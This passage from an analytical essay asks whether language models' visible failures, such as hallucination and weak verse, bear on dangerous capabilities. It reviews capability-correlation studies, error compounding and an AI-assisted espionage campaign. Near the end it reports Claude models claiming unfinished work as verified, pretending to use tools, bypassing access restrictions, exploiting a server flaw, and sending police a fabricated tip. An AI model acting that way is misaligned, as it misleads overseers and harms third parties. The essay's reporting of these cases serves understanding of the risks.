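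Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, offer stronger evidence, because they tested facts that the models had learned. They wrote short biographies that fitted two similar scientists, then added a fact that ruled one out. For example, a description of a famous physicist might add that he did not formulate special relativity, which rules out Albert Einstein and leaves Enrico Fermi. They also asked the models about the deciding facts separately. Across 2,925 questions and eight set-ups, models chose the wrong scientist between 2.5% and 37.2% of the time in the setting that relied most on recall. In many of these cases, the models answered the separate questions correctly, so they had the necessary knowledge but failed to use it.

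The same researchers wrote 500 everyday questions that each had a tempting wrong answer, like the car wash question in the table above. Gemini got 18 wrong, GPT 44, Claude 81 and DeepSeek 182. Hu and colleagues attribute the errors to frequency. Text about short distances usually recommends walking, and this association outweighs the less common one between a car wash and needing a car. Their mathematical model makes the simplifying assumption that the rest of the prompt doesn't shift the balance between the two candidates, so it describes how such an error could happen but doesn't prove that it happened that way.

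These results count in favour of the sceptics, since a failure to combine known facts could damage almost any kind of work. But the tenfold difference between models on the same questions counts against the view that the weakness is inherent to language models. People also fall for such questions. When asked how many of each animal Moses took onto the ark, many say two, even though they know it was Noah.

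An experiment from October 2026 separates noticing a problem from reporting it. In *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems. One problem in each pair was sound, and the other had a single changed number or assumption that made it physically impossible. The prompt didn't warn the models, and each reply had to end with "solved" or "cannot solve".

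One problem described a beam resting on a bed that could push it up but not hold it down. Under the stated loads, the left end should lift by 3.49 millimetres, but the flawed version included a gauge reading that showed the end moving down. GPT-6 Astra pointed out the contradiction and answered "cannot solve". Claude Fable 5.1 did too, but then set the reading aside, solved the rest of the problem and marked it "solved". Claude Sonnet 5 took the reading as proof that the end had stayed in contact, and Claude Haiku 4.5 based its whole answer on the reading.

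Fable 5.1 and two other recent Claude models failed to reject 12 of their 90 flawed problems. In all 12 replies the model stated the flaw, and in 11 it then solved a corrected problem. Other AI models classified the replies with no human check, but Yang and Wang confirmed the corrections by comparing the numbers. In five of the 11 cases, the model disclosed what it had done only in its prose. An engineering program that read just the final status would have treated all of these impossible problems as solved.

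These 12 replies are hard to blame on a missing picture of the world, because the models had worked out what the beam would do and noticed that the gauge reading didn't match. The form may be partly responsible, as it had no option for "solved after a correction". When Yang and Wang retested four models with "flawed" in place of "cannot solve" and asked them to explain the defect, three rejected significantly more of the impossible problems, and three solved fewer of the sound ones. Sonnet 5 is a better example for the sceptics, because on 14 of the 30 flawed problems it ran a check that should have exposed the flaw but drew the wrong conclusion.

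GPT-5.5 rejected 28 of the 30 impossible problems, although it could solve only 16 of a separate set of 25 sound ones. The same model bluffed on most of the AA-Omniscience questions it couldn't answer. Its bluffing about obscure facts evidently didn't come from a general inability to notice when something was wrong.

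## Asking whether weakness at one task predicts weakness at others

The third premise of the argument from visible failures is that a bad poem or an invented fact comes from a general weakness that would harm a model's other work. GPT-5.5 doesn't fit this pattern, but two tests of one model can't show how often weaknesses occur together. To find out, researchers have compared many models on many tests, using methods that psychologists developed to study people.

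### Why the inference works for people

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The psychologist Charles Spearman reported this in 1904, and later researchers have found the same pattern in many cultures. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation between human tests at 0.45 to 0.50. A correlation of 1 would mean that one score predicts the other exactly, and a correlation of 0 would mean that it doesn't help predict the other.

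Suppose scores on a vocabulary test and a spatial reasoning test each follow a bell curve, and the correlation between them is 0.5. People who score one standard deviation below average on vocabulary, which is worse than about 84% of people, will on average score half a standard deviation below average on spatial reasoning. Each of them has about a 72% chance of being below average at spatial reasoning, compared with 50% for someone picked at random. The vocabulary score is useful evidence, but more than a quarter of people with that score will be above average at spatial reasoning.

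Psychologists summarise the pattern with a general factor, a single number for each person that accounts for as much as possible of what the tests have in common. It accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation in people's scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) outlines a long dispute over what the factor is. Some psychologists think it reflects a real property of the brain, such as processing speed. Others think it appears because different tests draw on many of the same small processes. Either way, we can use a person's score on one test to predict their score on another, but only within the population that the psychologists tested. An adult who can't count the syllables in a line would probably struggle with a spreadsheet too, but we can't assume the same of a chatbot.

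### A common factor among models

Scores on different tasks also tend to correlate when the test-takers are language models. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) found an average correlation of 0.56 across 27 tasks. Three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting text), explained most of the variation. The statistical fit was poor, as they expected with only 29 models. Ilić and Gignac, using far more models, found an average correlation of 0.73 and needed only a general factor and a smaller one for knowledge and reading.

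Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation. They then used GPT-4's scores on simple tests to predict how well it would carry out multi-step tasks as an agent. The prediction was accurate, even though they had fitted it only to models weaker than GPT-3.5. Low scores on simple tests therefore helped predict performance on harder tasks, at least among the models of that time.

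Krakauer (2026) and Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) each also find one general factor. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama and colleagues analysed the scores of 156 models on 10 tests.

| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 82% by three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% by one factor |
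| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Nearly 80% by one component, 97% by three |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% by one component |

These percentages aren't directly comparable, because a narrow set of tests gives a higher figure. Ilić and Gignac's three tests of specialised knowledge correlated at 0.98 or 0.99, so they measured nearly the same thing three times. The number of tests matters as well. If every pair among *k* tests has the same correlation *r*, the first component's share is

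(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*,

which is 20% for five tests that have nothing to do with each other. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the disagreement over the number of factors partly to a lack of variety in the tests.

*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by the research group Epoch AI, used a larger and more varied set of tests and found that the first component captured only about half the variation. A second component, of borderline statistical significance, separated models that were good at operating computers and completing office tasks from models that were better at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI called it "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

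Even so, the inference looks stronger for models than for people. In January 2026 Epoch AI reported a median correlation of 0.73 between models' rankings on different tests. The correlation was only a little lower when the tests came from different fields, such as coding and mathematics. With a correlation of 0.73, a model one standard deviation below average on one test has about an 86% chance of being below average on another, compared with 72% for people under the same assumptions.

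None of the tests that Burnell, Ilić, Ruan and their colleagues used involves writing verse, so we can't infer from these correlations whether performance at poetry is related to performance at other tasks. Some visible failures may not be, since hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience depend mostly on a model's willingness to abstain.

### How much is due to size and age

The models in these studies differ greatly, with Burnell and colleagues' ranging from 0.41 billion to 530 billion parameters. A small, old model does badly at nearly everything and a large, new one does much better, so any two tests will correlate even if they have nothing else in common. Similarly, shoe size and reading ability correlate across a primary school because older children have bigger feet and read better, but within one class shoe size doesn't predict how well a child reads.

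A calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a model's score on each test is the sum of a shared part, which depends on the model's size and age, and a separate part unrelated to any other test. If the variance of the shared part is three times that of the separate part, every pair of tests will correlate at 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. Among models of similar size and age, the shared part varies less. If its variance falls to a third of the separate part's, the correlation drops to (1/3)/(1/3 + 1) = 0.25, and among models of exactly the same size and age it would be zero.

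Several researchers have tried to remove these influences. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) adjusted for the number of parameters, and Krakauer and *One Capability or Many?* (2026) adjusted for release date.

| Study | What it measures | Before | After | Adjusted for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns | Average correlation between 19 tasks | 0.64 | 0.48 | Size |
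| Krakauer | First component's share of variation | 90% | 77% | Release date |
| *One Capability or Many?* | First factor's share of the variation that tests have in common | 74.5% | 59.6% | Release date |

The common factor shrinks in all three but doesn't disappear. Kearns' adjusted correlation of 0.48 is about the same as the human figure. Some of what remains may come from size and age, since neither adjustment covers training methods or data quality. But it would be wrong to dismiss the factor as an illusion.

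Krakauer also argues that models are becoming more specialised. The first component explained 92% of the variation among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among seven from the following six months. It explained 64% among later models, but there were only four of them. Because the correlations left after removing the general factor are mostly negative, he also concludes that being good at one kind of test comes at the expense of another. This is doubtful, because when five tests contribute almost equally to a component, subtracting it forces each model's leftover scores to add up to roughly zero. The correlations between them must then average about −1/4, close to the −0.24 Krakauer found.

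A more basic limitation is that correlations compare models with one another and ignore how hard each test is. Suppose three models score 90, 94 and 98 on mathematics and 5, 7 and 9 on metre. The scores correlate perfectly, yet every model is excellent at mathematics and very poor at metre. A strong common factor is therefore compatible with a very uneven profile. The studies address whether a model that is worse than other models at one task will also be worse than them at another, but the argument from visible failures requires that an AI system worse than people at verse will be worse than people at dangerous work.

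Haznitrama and colleagues found both. They confirmed the common factor, and they also gave ten models and eleven people a memory test in which the player has to find tokens hidden in boxes without rechecking empty ones. People averaged 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 when they could see their earlier moves, so remembering was the hard part for them. The models could always see their earlier moves, but GPT-5 scored 0.63 on one version that showed the boxes as a picture. It scored 0.99 when the same version came with a description in words. Its low score came from difficulty working with the picture, although a low score in a person would suggest poor memory.

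Researchers could test the third premise directly for verse by giving twenty leading models, released within a few months of each other, several newly invented poetic forms with full reasoning time, then comparing the results with the models' scores on a hacking test. With twenty models, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.44 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Even a strong correlation would show only that models worse at verse tend to be worse at hacking than the other models tested, not that they are poor hackers by human standards.

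### Measuring jaggedness

Researchers call a model "jagged" if its abilities are uneven in a different way from people's, who also have strengths and weaknesses. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) proposes a way to measure this jaggedness.

The first step puts every test on a common scale. For test *i*, take the model's score *x*ᵢ, subtract the human average μᵢ, and divide by the human standard deviation σᵢ. The result, called a z-score, is the number of standard deviations by which the model is above or below the average person. Morris and colleagues clip it at a limit *C*, for example 3, so that one vastly superhuman score can't swamp the others:

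*z*ᵢ = max(−*C*, min(*C*, (*x*ᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ)).

The jaggedness index *J* is the standard deviation of the clipped scores. With *N* tests whose average clipped score is *m*,

*J* = √[ ((*z*₁ − *m*)² + … + (*z*ₙ − *m*)²) / *N* ].

A model that is equally far above people on every test has a *J* of 0, and so does one that is equally far below them. *J* therefore measures unevenness and doesn't show how capable a model is.

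Morris and colleagues illustrate the method with two Google models and two tests, AIME and ARC-AGI-1. AIME is a 15-question mathematics competition for strong school students, and ARC-AGI-1 is the oldest set of ARC visual puzzles.

| | AIME 2025 | ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Human average | 6.24 | 64.2% |
| Human standard deviation | 3.5 | 22.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 (*z* = 1.99) | 41% (*z* = −1.02) |
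| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 (*z* = 2.29) | 75% (*z* = 0.47) |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's average is (1.99 − 1.02)/2, or about 0.49. Both scores are about 1.5 away from it, so *J* is about 1.5. Gemini 3 Pro's average is 1.38 and its *J* is 0.91. The newer model is better at both tests, and it is less jagged because it improved more at the puzzles than at the other test.

This example explains the formula well but is almost no evidence about the models. With two tests, *J* is half the gap between the scores, so it depends entirely on which tests someone chooses. If we added a poetry test on which both models scored two standard deviations below people, *J* would be 1.70 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.76 for Gemini 3 Pro, so the newer model would be slightly more jagged.

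The tests also use different human comparison groups. The mathematics scores come from people who had qualified for a hard competition, which Morris and colleagues treat as an expert group. If the comparison were with the general public, both models would probably have reached the limit of 3, giving *J* values of about 2.0 and 1.3. A perfect AIME score is worth only 2.50 on this scale, so a model that can prove new theorems gets the same mark as a student who answers all 15 questions. *J* could therefore fall only because the models could not score any higher on the easier test.

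### Floors and peaks

Morris and colleagues think the floor of a model's abilities, meaning the level it reaches across all tasks, can be a warning sign of danger. Planning a biological attack or a complicated network intrusion requires reasoning, specialist knowledge and often coding, so a model that is poor at many basic things is less likely to manage it. They also suggest that dangerous peaks become more likely as the floor rises, because a specialised skill has more to build on. On this view, a model that loses track of a conversation, can't follow a plan and fails at easy arithmetic is probably further from dangerous general capability than a model without these weaknesses.

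But Morris and colleagues warn that anyone who tracks only a model's weakest abilities could be surprised by its strongest. A model exceptionally good at finding software flaws could endanger power grids or banks while still poor at other tasks, because a person can supply the skills it lacks. Uneven ability might make a system easier to control, because it would depend on people to fill the gaps. It might also lead to accidents if a system with superhuman skill in one field had too little common sense to foresee the consequences. They offer these as possibilities for others to test and have no data linking *J* to actual harm.

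One bad poem is weak evidence about a model's minimum level of ability across tasks, because it shows weakness in only one skill. A long list of unrelated failures would be much better evidence, if current models still failed in all these ways with reworded prompts, more time to reason and access to tools.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell draws a more sceptical conclusion from uneven performance. In *Jagged Intelligence*, a June 2026 essay in The Yale Review, she argues that the unevenness comes from intrinsic limits of language models. They learn by passively predicting text, whereas people seek out information, act in the world and care about the consequences. Models therefore do well but then fail unexpectedly, especially on tasks that differ from their training data.

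One of Mitchell's examples is a word problem about a boy who picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of them are smaller than average. The size of those five doesn't affect the total, which is 190. Researchers at Apple found that adding irrelevant details like this made every model they tested do substantially worse. Current models may well be better at ignoring such details, so the experiment needs repeating. Mitchell also cites Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said in autumn 2025 that models generalise dramatically worse than people and called the problem fundamental.

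Mitchell writes that in people one skill often predicts similar skills, but that in AI it doesn't. This can be true alongside the correlations of 0.7 and above, because those compare different models' average scores over hundreds of questions. Mitchell is describing how one model can solve a problem and then fail at a slight variation of it.

Mitchell's claim weakens arguments on both sides. If a model's success on one problem doesn't predict its success on the next, a high test score is weak evidence that it can carry out a long and unfamiliar project, which is close to the argument of *A Bear Case*. By the same reasoning, a failed sonnet is weak evidence that the model can't break into a computer. Mitchell doesn't infer that these systems are safe, and her essay's subtitle describes the unknowns about them as dangerous.

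### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is now the clearest example of a peak in language models' uneven abilities. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, The Decoder reported. By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. The Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, was proved with AI in November. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), djbinder examined the 100 open problems that papers mention most and found that 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025.

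Models still had weaknesses despite these results. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described a new test on which models struggled to learn from experience at a complicated board game. GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved open problems when it did badly on the ARC-AGI-3 games, though this was partly because of the harness. The best models still get some of the easy questions in *Humanity's First Exam* wrong, most often when they have to look at a picture. It would be very unusual for a human mathematician of this calibre to misread simple signs.

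Two features of mathematics help to explain the peak. One is that answers can be checked. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify, though brute force would have been very unlikely to find it. But counterexamples made up only a fifth of the AI results in djbinder's wider list of 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Proofs take longer to check, but a computer can check them if they are written in a formal language.

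Checkable answers help during training as well. A developer can give a model many problems, mark its answers automatically, and adjust the model towards whatever worked. Morris and colleagues suggest that this kind of training may make models more jagged. No comparable automatic marking exists for idiosyncrasy, the quality on which the best model in POEMetric fell furthest behind the poets.

The other feature is effort. AI companies have treated famous open problems as a benchmark, a practice that 25 Fields Medal winners criticised in September 2026 in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Effort matters because it is uncertain what the common factor in test scores reflects. Epoch AI describes two possibilities that would produce much the same scores. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and improving it improves everything.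 In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together only because developers work on all of them at once.

Epoch AI took the second component as slight evidence for the contingent view. Anthropic had concentrated on coding and computer use, and its 2025 models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. By the following July, Fable had found the Jacobian counterexample. That fits either view, since Anthropic's models had improved at most things and the company may also have trained them harder on mathematics.

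If the contingent view is right, bad verse mainly shows that no developer has thought it worth the cost of fixing, and models will become strong wherever answers are easy to check and someone pays for the training. Hacking is easy to check, because an attack on a test computer either works or fails. If the deep view is right, weakness in verse does lower our estimate of a model's other abilities. But strength in mathematics must then raise that estimate, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis should raise it far more than a line with nine syllables lowers it.

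## Asking whether a dangerous task needs the missing skill

Even if weakness at verse predicted weakness elsewhere, it would bear on danger only if the fourth premise were true, that causing severe harm requires skills the model lacks. Breaking into a power company's network, for example, doesn't require writing a ten-syllable line or proving the Riemann hypothesis. To test the premise, we can list the skills a dangerous project needs and ask whether each known failure would block the project, slow it or have no effect.

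### The three dangers as lists of skills

A model's failure at a skill blocks a dangerous project when nobody involved has another way to get that work done. It slows the project when people, tools or repeated attempts can fill the gap but take extra time or money, or raise the risk of discovery. It has no effect when no stage of the project uses the skill.

A cyberattack consists mostly of finding and exploiting software flaws. Someone making a biological weapon needs scientific knowledge, materials, a long run of successful laboratory work and a way to tell whether the result works. An AI system acting harmfully on its own has to keep a plan going for weeks without being stopped, obtain access and resources, and notice when the plan is failing.

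| Failure | Cyberattack run by people with AI help | Biological weapon made by people with AI help | System acting on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad metre | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
| Poor recall without sources | Slows a little, since the system can look things up and test them | Slows experts; may block novices, who can't recognise a wrong figure | Slows, if the system can search |
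| Unreliable reporting of results | Slows, since the attackers must check each claim | Slows experts considerably; may block novices | May block long projects, but false reports could also hide them from supervisors |

These entries are rough judgements, and they depend heavily on who is doing the work. A chemist who sees an impossible quantity in a set of instructions will correct it, while a beginner may follow it. When a system works alone, nobody else can correct its mistakes, so a failure that would slow a team of people could stop the system.

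If a sonnet went wrong because the model has trouble meeting several demands at once, that trouble needs a separate row from metre, and it would at least slow all three projects. *A Bear Case* would add a row for losing track of long tasks, with "blocks" in the last column. A list based on how people do a job can also include skills a machine doesn't need, as Hofstadter's did for chess.

### Small errors over many steps

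The best case that hallucination protects us from danger is that harmful projects are long and errors compound. Suppose each step fails with probability *e*, independently of the others, and one failure ruins the project. The chance of completing *n* steps is then

(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

With an error rate of *e* = 0.01 per step, a system completes 37% of 100-step projects but only about one in 23,000 projects of 1,000 steps. On this view, an error rate that a chatbot user would hardly notice rules out any long and dangerous project.

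In talks in 2023, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, popularised a version of this argument that applies to tokens. If every token has some chance of taking an answer outside the set of correct ones, and nothing brings it back, a long enough answer will almost certainly be wrong. LeCun concluded that language models of this kind were doomed without a major redesign.

If we apply the argument to tokens, we should see far more failure than we do. For a 10,000-token answer to be right even half the time, *e* would have to be below 0.00007, yet models now often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Most tokens don't commit the model to anything, and a model that reasons before answering can notice and correct a mistake. The argument is much stronger for steps that nobody can undo, such as using up a laboratory's only sample.

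The formula also assumes that nobody catches an error before it does damage. If a checker catches a share *c* of the errors and the system then corrects them, the error rate per step falls to *e*(1 − *c*). Catching 95% of errors therefore has the same effect as making the system err one-twentieth as often.

| Steps | No checker | Checker catches 95% | Checker catches 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 95% | 99% |
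| 1,000 | 0.004% | 61% | 90% |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 0.7% | 37% |

Even the 95% checker isn't good enough at 10,000 steps, so LeCun's argument still applies to very long projects. Checking is also harder when errors look like successes. If one error in ten is a kind the checker can never detect, the success rate at 1,000 steps can't exceed 37%, even if the checker catches all the others. A second copy of the same model may be a poor checker because it could accept the same false statements.

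### Whether agents have a half-life

Real tasks don't come divided into equal steps, so Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, measured them by time instead. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used data from the research organisation METR, which had timed skilled people on 170 tasks, mostly in software and research, and given the same tasks to AI agents. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time, much as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. If *T* is the length of task that the agent completes half the time, its success rate on a task of length *t* is

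2^(−*t*/*T*).

Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

High reliability is then possible only on very short tasks. An agent would reach 80% success on tasks about a third as long as *T*, and 99% on tasks about a seventieth as long. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, had a *T* of 59 minutes, so it would have been 99% reliable only on tasks that take people about 51 seconds or less. Ord thought the pattern suggested that long tasks consist of many parts that all have to go right, and that the agents of the time were bad at recovering from mistakes. But he called the evidence only suggestive, and he didn't know whether the pattern would hold for other kinds of task.

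People in the same data did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. They succeeded on about 50% of tasks that take an hour and a half and more than 20% of tasks that take 12 hours, where a constant failure rate would give 0.4%. (Ord's paper gives 6.25%, but 0.4% follows from his own rule.) Either people are better at repairing their mistakes, or the figures mix strong workers with weak ones.

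Later analysis changed Ord's mind. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, recounts how Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve, which we can write as

2^(−(*t*/*T*)^κ).

A κ of 1 gives Ord's constant failure rate, and when κ is smaller, the risk of failure appears to fall as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated κ at about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. On a task eight times as long as *T*, these values give success rates of about 22% for people and 1% to 9% for models, compared with 0.4% under a constant rate. In 2026 Ord accepted that agents' failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on".

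Zhao argues that this conclusion doesn't follow either, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of failing each hour on half its tasks and a 50% chance on the other half. It will fail 30% of all tasks in the first hour. By the fifth hour, most of the remaining tasks are easy, and the agent fails only about 13% of those remaining in that hour, although the risk within each task never changed. An anonymous paper that Zhao discusses tried to correct for this mixing and concluded that the risk rises during a task.

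*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), by Akshit Sinha and colleagues, tested how well models carry out a plan when given the plan and all the necessary knowledge. Each model received a dictionary that gave every word a number, was told which words to look up at each turn, and had to keep a running total. Models made more mistakes when the conversation already contained some of their own. Larger models still had this problem, but reasoning before each answer largely eliminated it. GPT-5 with reasoning carried out more than 1,000 steps in a single turn.

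Sinha and colleagues also pointed out that gains in accuracy compound, just as errors do. If a system's accuracy on one step is *p*, the number of steps it can complete half the time is ln 0.5 / ln *p*. This is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. On a project of 500 steps, the same improvement raises the chance of success from under 1% to 61%. Someone testing a chatbot with short questions would barely notice the improvement, so compounding error is a poor reason to expect slow progress.

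Zhao later tested whether length itself makes steps harder. In four experiments with two open reasoning models, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the first steps, which both versions shared. The models had made no extra mistakes by that point, so the effect Sinha and colleagues found can't explain the drop. The longer lists in the prompt seemed to account for the largest part of it. Ord's constant rate is therefore a useful approximation for one set of tasks, but not a sound basis for calculating how a system would do on a dangerous project lasting months.

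### Repeated attempts with a checker

As with the sonnets, repeated attempts can make up for a low success rate. With a 5% chance of success each time, the chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%.

Repeated attempts help only when the person can recognise a success and tolerate the failures. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 attempts are good, and a checker accepts all of them but also accepts 10% of the bad ones. It will accept 50 good results and 95 bad ones, so about two-thirds of what it accepts will be useless. If the person can identify the useless results only by building and testing them, the repeated attempts have moved most of the work to a later stage.

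The attempts also have to be independent, and for AI agents they often aren't. Nguyen and Fithian, whose analysis Zhao cites, looked at repeated runs of the same tasks in METR's data. The runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if they had been independent. Trying again can then help much less. If an average success rate of 5% comes from a 10% chance on half the problems and no chance on the others, 50 attempts will solve only about half the problems, compared with 92% if every problem had a 5% chance. This affects an attacker less if any of many targets will do, because the agent only has to be capable of breaching one of them.

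Trial and error works better in software than in laboratory biology. An agent can find out in seconds whether a program runs, then try something else. A biology experiment can take weeks, and if it fails, it may be unclear which of several steps went wrong. Fifty attempts in succession take less than an hour at one minute each, but almost three years at three weeks each. Running experiments side by side is faster but requires more materials, equipment and trained people. The contrast isn't absolute, since a clumsy attack on a real network can alert the defenders, and a biologist can do some of the work on a computer.

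Slow feedback also affects the people who test models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two of its most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, acknowledges that the company could not check in practice whether the biological designs they produced would work. Experts who tried to get harmful help from the model found that its plans were over-optimistic and underestimated how failures accumulate over a long series of laboratory steps, as LeCun argues errors do in a language model's output. Hallucination is therefore a more serious obstacle in biology than in hacking, and most serious for a novice working alone.

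### An espionage campaign with invented findings

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented case of hallucination during a real attack. In September 2025 the company discovered that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using Claude Code, its programming agent, to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group succeeded in a handful of cases. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the important steps.

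Claude often exaggerated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It reported login details that didn't work, and it presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The attackers had to check everything it told them, and Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Checking Claude's work doesn't seem to have taken people long. In one of Anthropic's examples, a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing one to four hours of Claude's work. In another, the review took 5 to 20 minutes for two to six hours of work. Reviewing therefore took only about 3% to 6% as long as the work itself. Many of Claude's claims were also easy to verify, such as whether a stolen password opened an account.

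In this case, hallucination slowed the attack but didn't block it, which fits the table of skills. We can't tell how many more of the 30 organisations the group would have entered if Claude had been reliable. The attackers were well-resourced professionals, and its hallucinations might have misled amateurs more often. Nearly all the evidence comes from Anthropic, which could see only what happened on its own systems and has a commercial interest in presenting its models as powerful and its monitoring as effective. That interest gives it no obvious reason to invent the hallucinations.

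### The models withdrawn in June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5, the same underlying model without some of the safeguards, went only to vetted partners. Three days later the US Commerce Department restricted both. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence to give access to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report for Reuters that the company could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and DW quoted Anthropic as saying that Fable 5 would return the next day.

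These models still hallucinated. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 came first for recall on AA-Omniscience, the test of factual knowledge, but only 15th for avoiding false answers. When Anthropic gave Mythos 5 hard prompts that asked it to use a tool it didn't have, it pretended to have used the tool 13% of the time. When the prompt mentioned an attachment or earlier conversation that didn't exist, it made something up 18% of the time. Anthropic reported that a later version, Mythos 5.1, abstained less often on factual questions and gave more right answers and more wrong ones.

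Anthropic also looked for mistakes in 886 everyday uses of the model by its own staff. In 41 of them the model stated an unverified guess as fact, in 16 it reported work as done or verified when it wasn't, and in 3 it invented important details. In one case an engineer asked the model to watch a new software release. The model checked for one type of error and reported that all was well, while 77,000 errors of another type built up. The engineer caught several of the model's later mistakes just by saying that something didn't make sense.

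The same unreliability appeared in biology, alongside results that worried Anthropic. Its expert testers complained of invented citations and data. In chemistry, they found that the model presented quantities with equal confidence whether it had looked them up, estimated them or made them up, so testers had to recalculate the quantities to tell the difference. But in an exercise on protecting rice from a hypothetical engineered disease, two of the three teams led by general biologists beat all three teams led by specialists in plant disease. Each team had 16 hours with Mythos 5, and expert graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

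Six teams are too few to establish much, and none worked without the model for comparison. In a separate trial about causing a biological catastrophe, every team's plan had critical gaps. Anthropic decided to treat the model as able to help people with basic training make known weapons. It judged that the model couldn't replace leading experts in developing new ones, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models.

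Anthropic based that conclusion more on the model's lack of original ideas and poor strategic judgement than on hallucination. It expected better prompts and software to remove much of the hallucination. Testers said the model was good at recombining published knowledge but rarely suggested anything new. That weakness is closer to what critics find in machine poetry than to an invented citation. We don't know that the two have the same cause, but a model's dull poems are a better sign than its bad metre of a weakness that might matter in biology.

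The government's order is much weaker evidence of danger than these tests. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* says that the government's letter gave no specific details of the concern. Anthropic believed the concern was a way of getting around Fable 5's safeguards. The company had seen a demonstration in which this technique uncovered a few minor, already known software flaws, and it said that other public models could find them without the technique.

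Outsiders had little chance to judge who was right. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted at the time that the government had not published the order. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a congressional committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and were not legally required to (S&P Global, 2026).

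Officials may restrict a product because they have secret evidence that it is dangerous. They may also act on a small chance of a very large harm, misunderstand a demonstration, or want to keep a useful technology from a rival. Thomas and colleagues mention concern in Washington about military intelligence services in China and Russia. An outsider who sees only the order can't tell which of these reasons applied. Lifting the order doesn't prove that the models were safe, and Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem. To settle the dispute, someone independent would have to repeat the demonstration and compare the results with what other models and ordinary tools can do.

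### When unreliability does the harm

An unreliable system is less useful to an attacker, but it can also do damage nobody wanted. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes Claude models exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, and bypassing restrictions on data that required payment or an access token. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases caused minimal harm.

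One of them began with an invented fact. In July, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was assigned to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page, about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, had a form for sending tips to the police. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the model's tip, in which it claimed to recall seeing someone "matching the description" in the area. The page didn't contain a description. Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but hadn't ruled out submitting forms.

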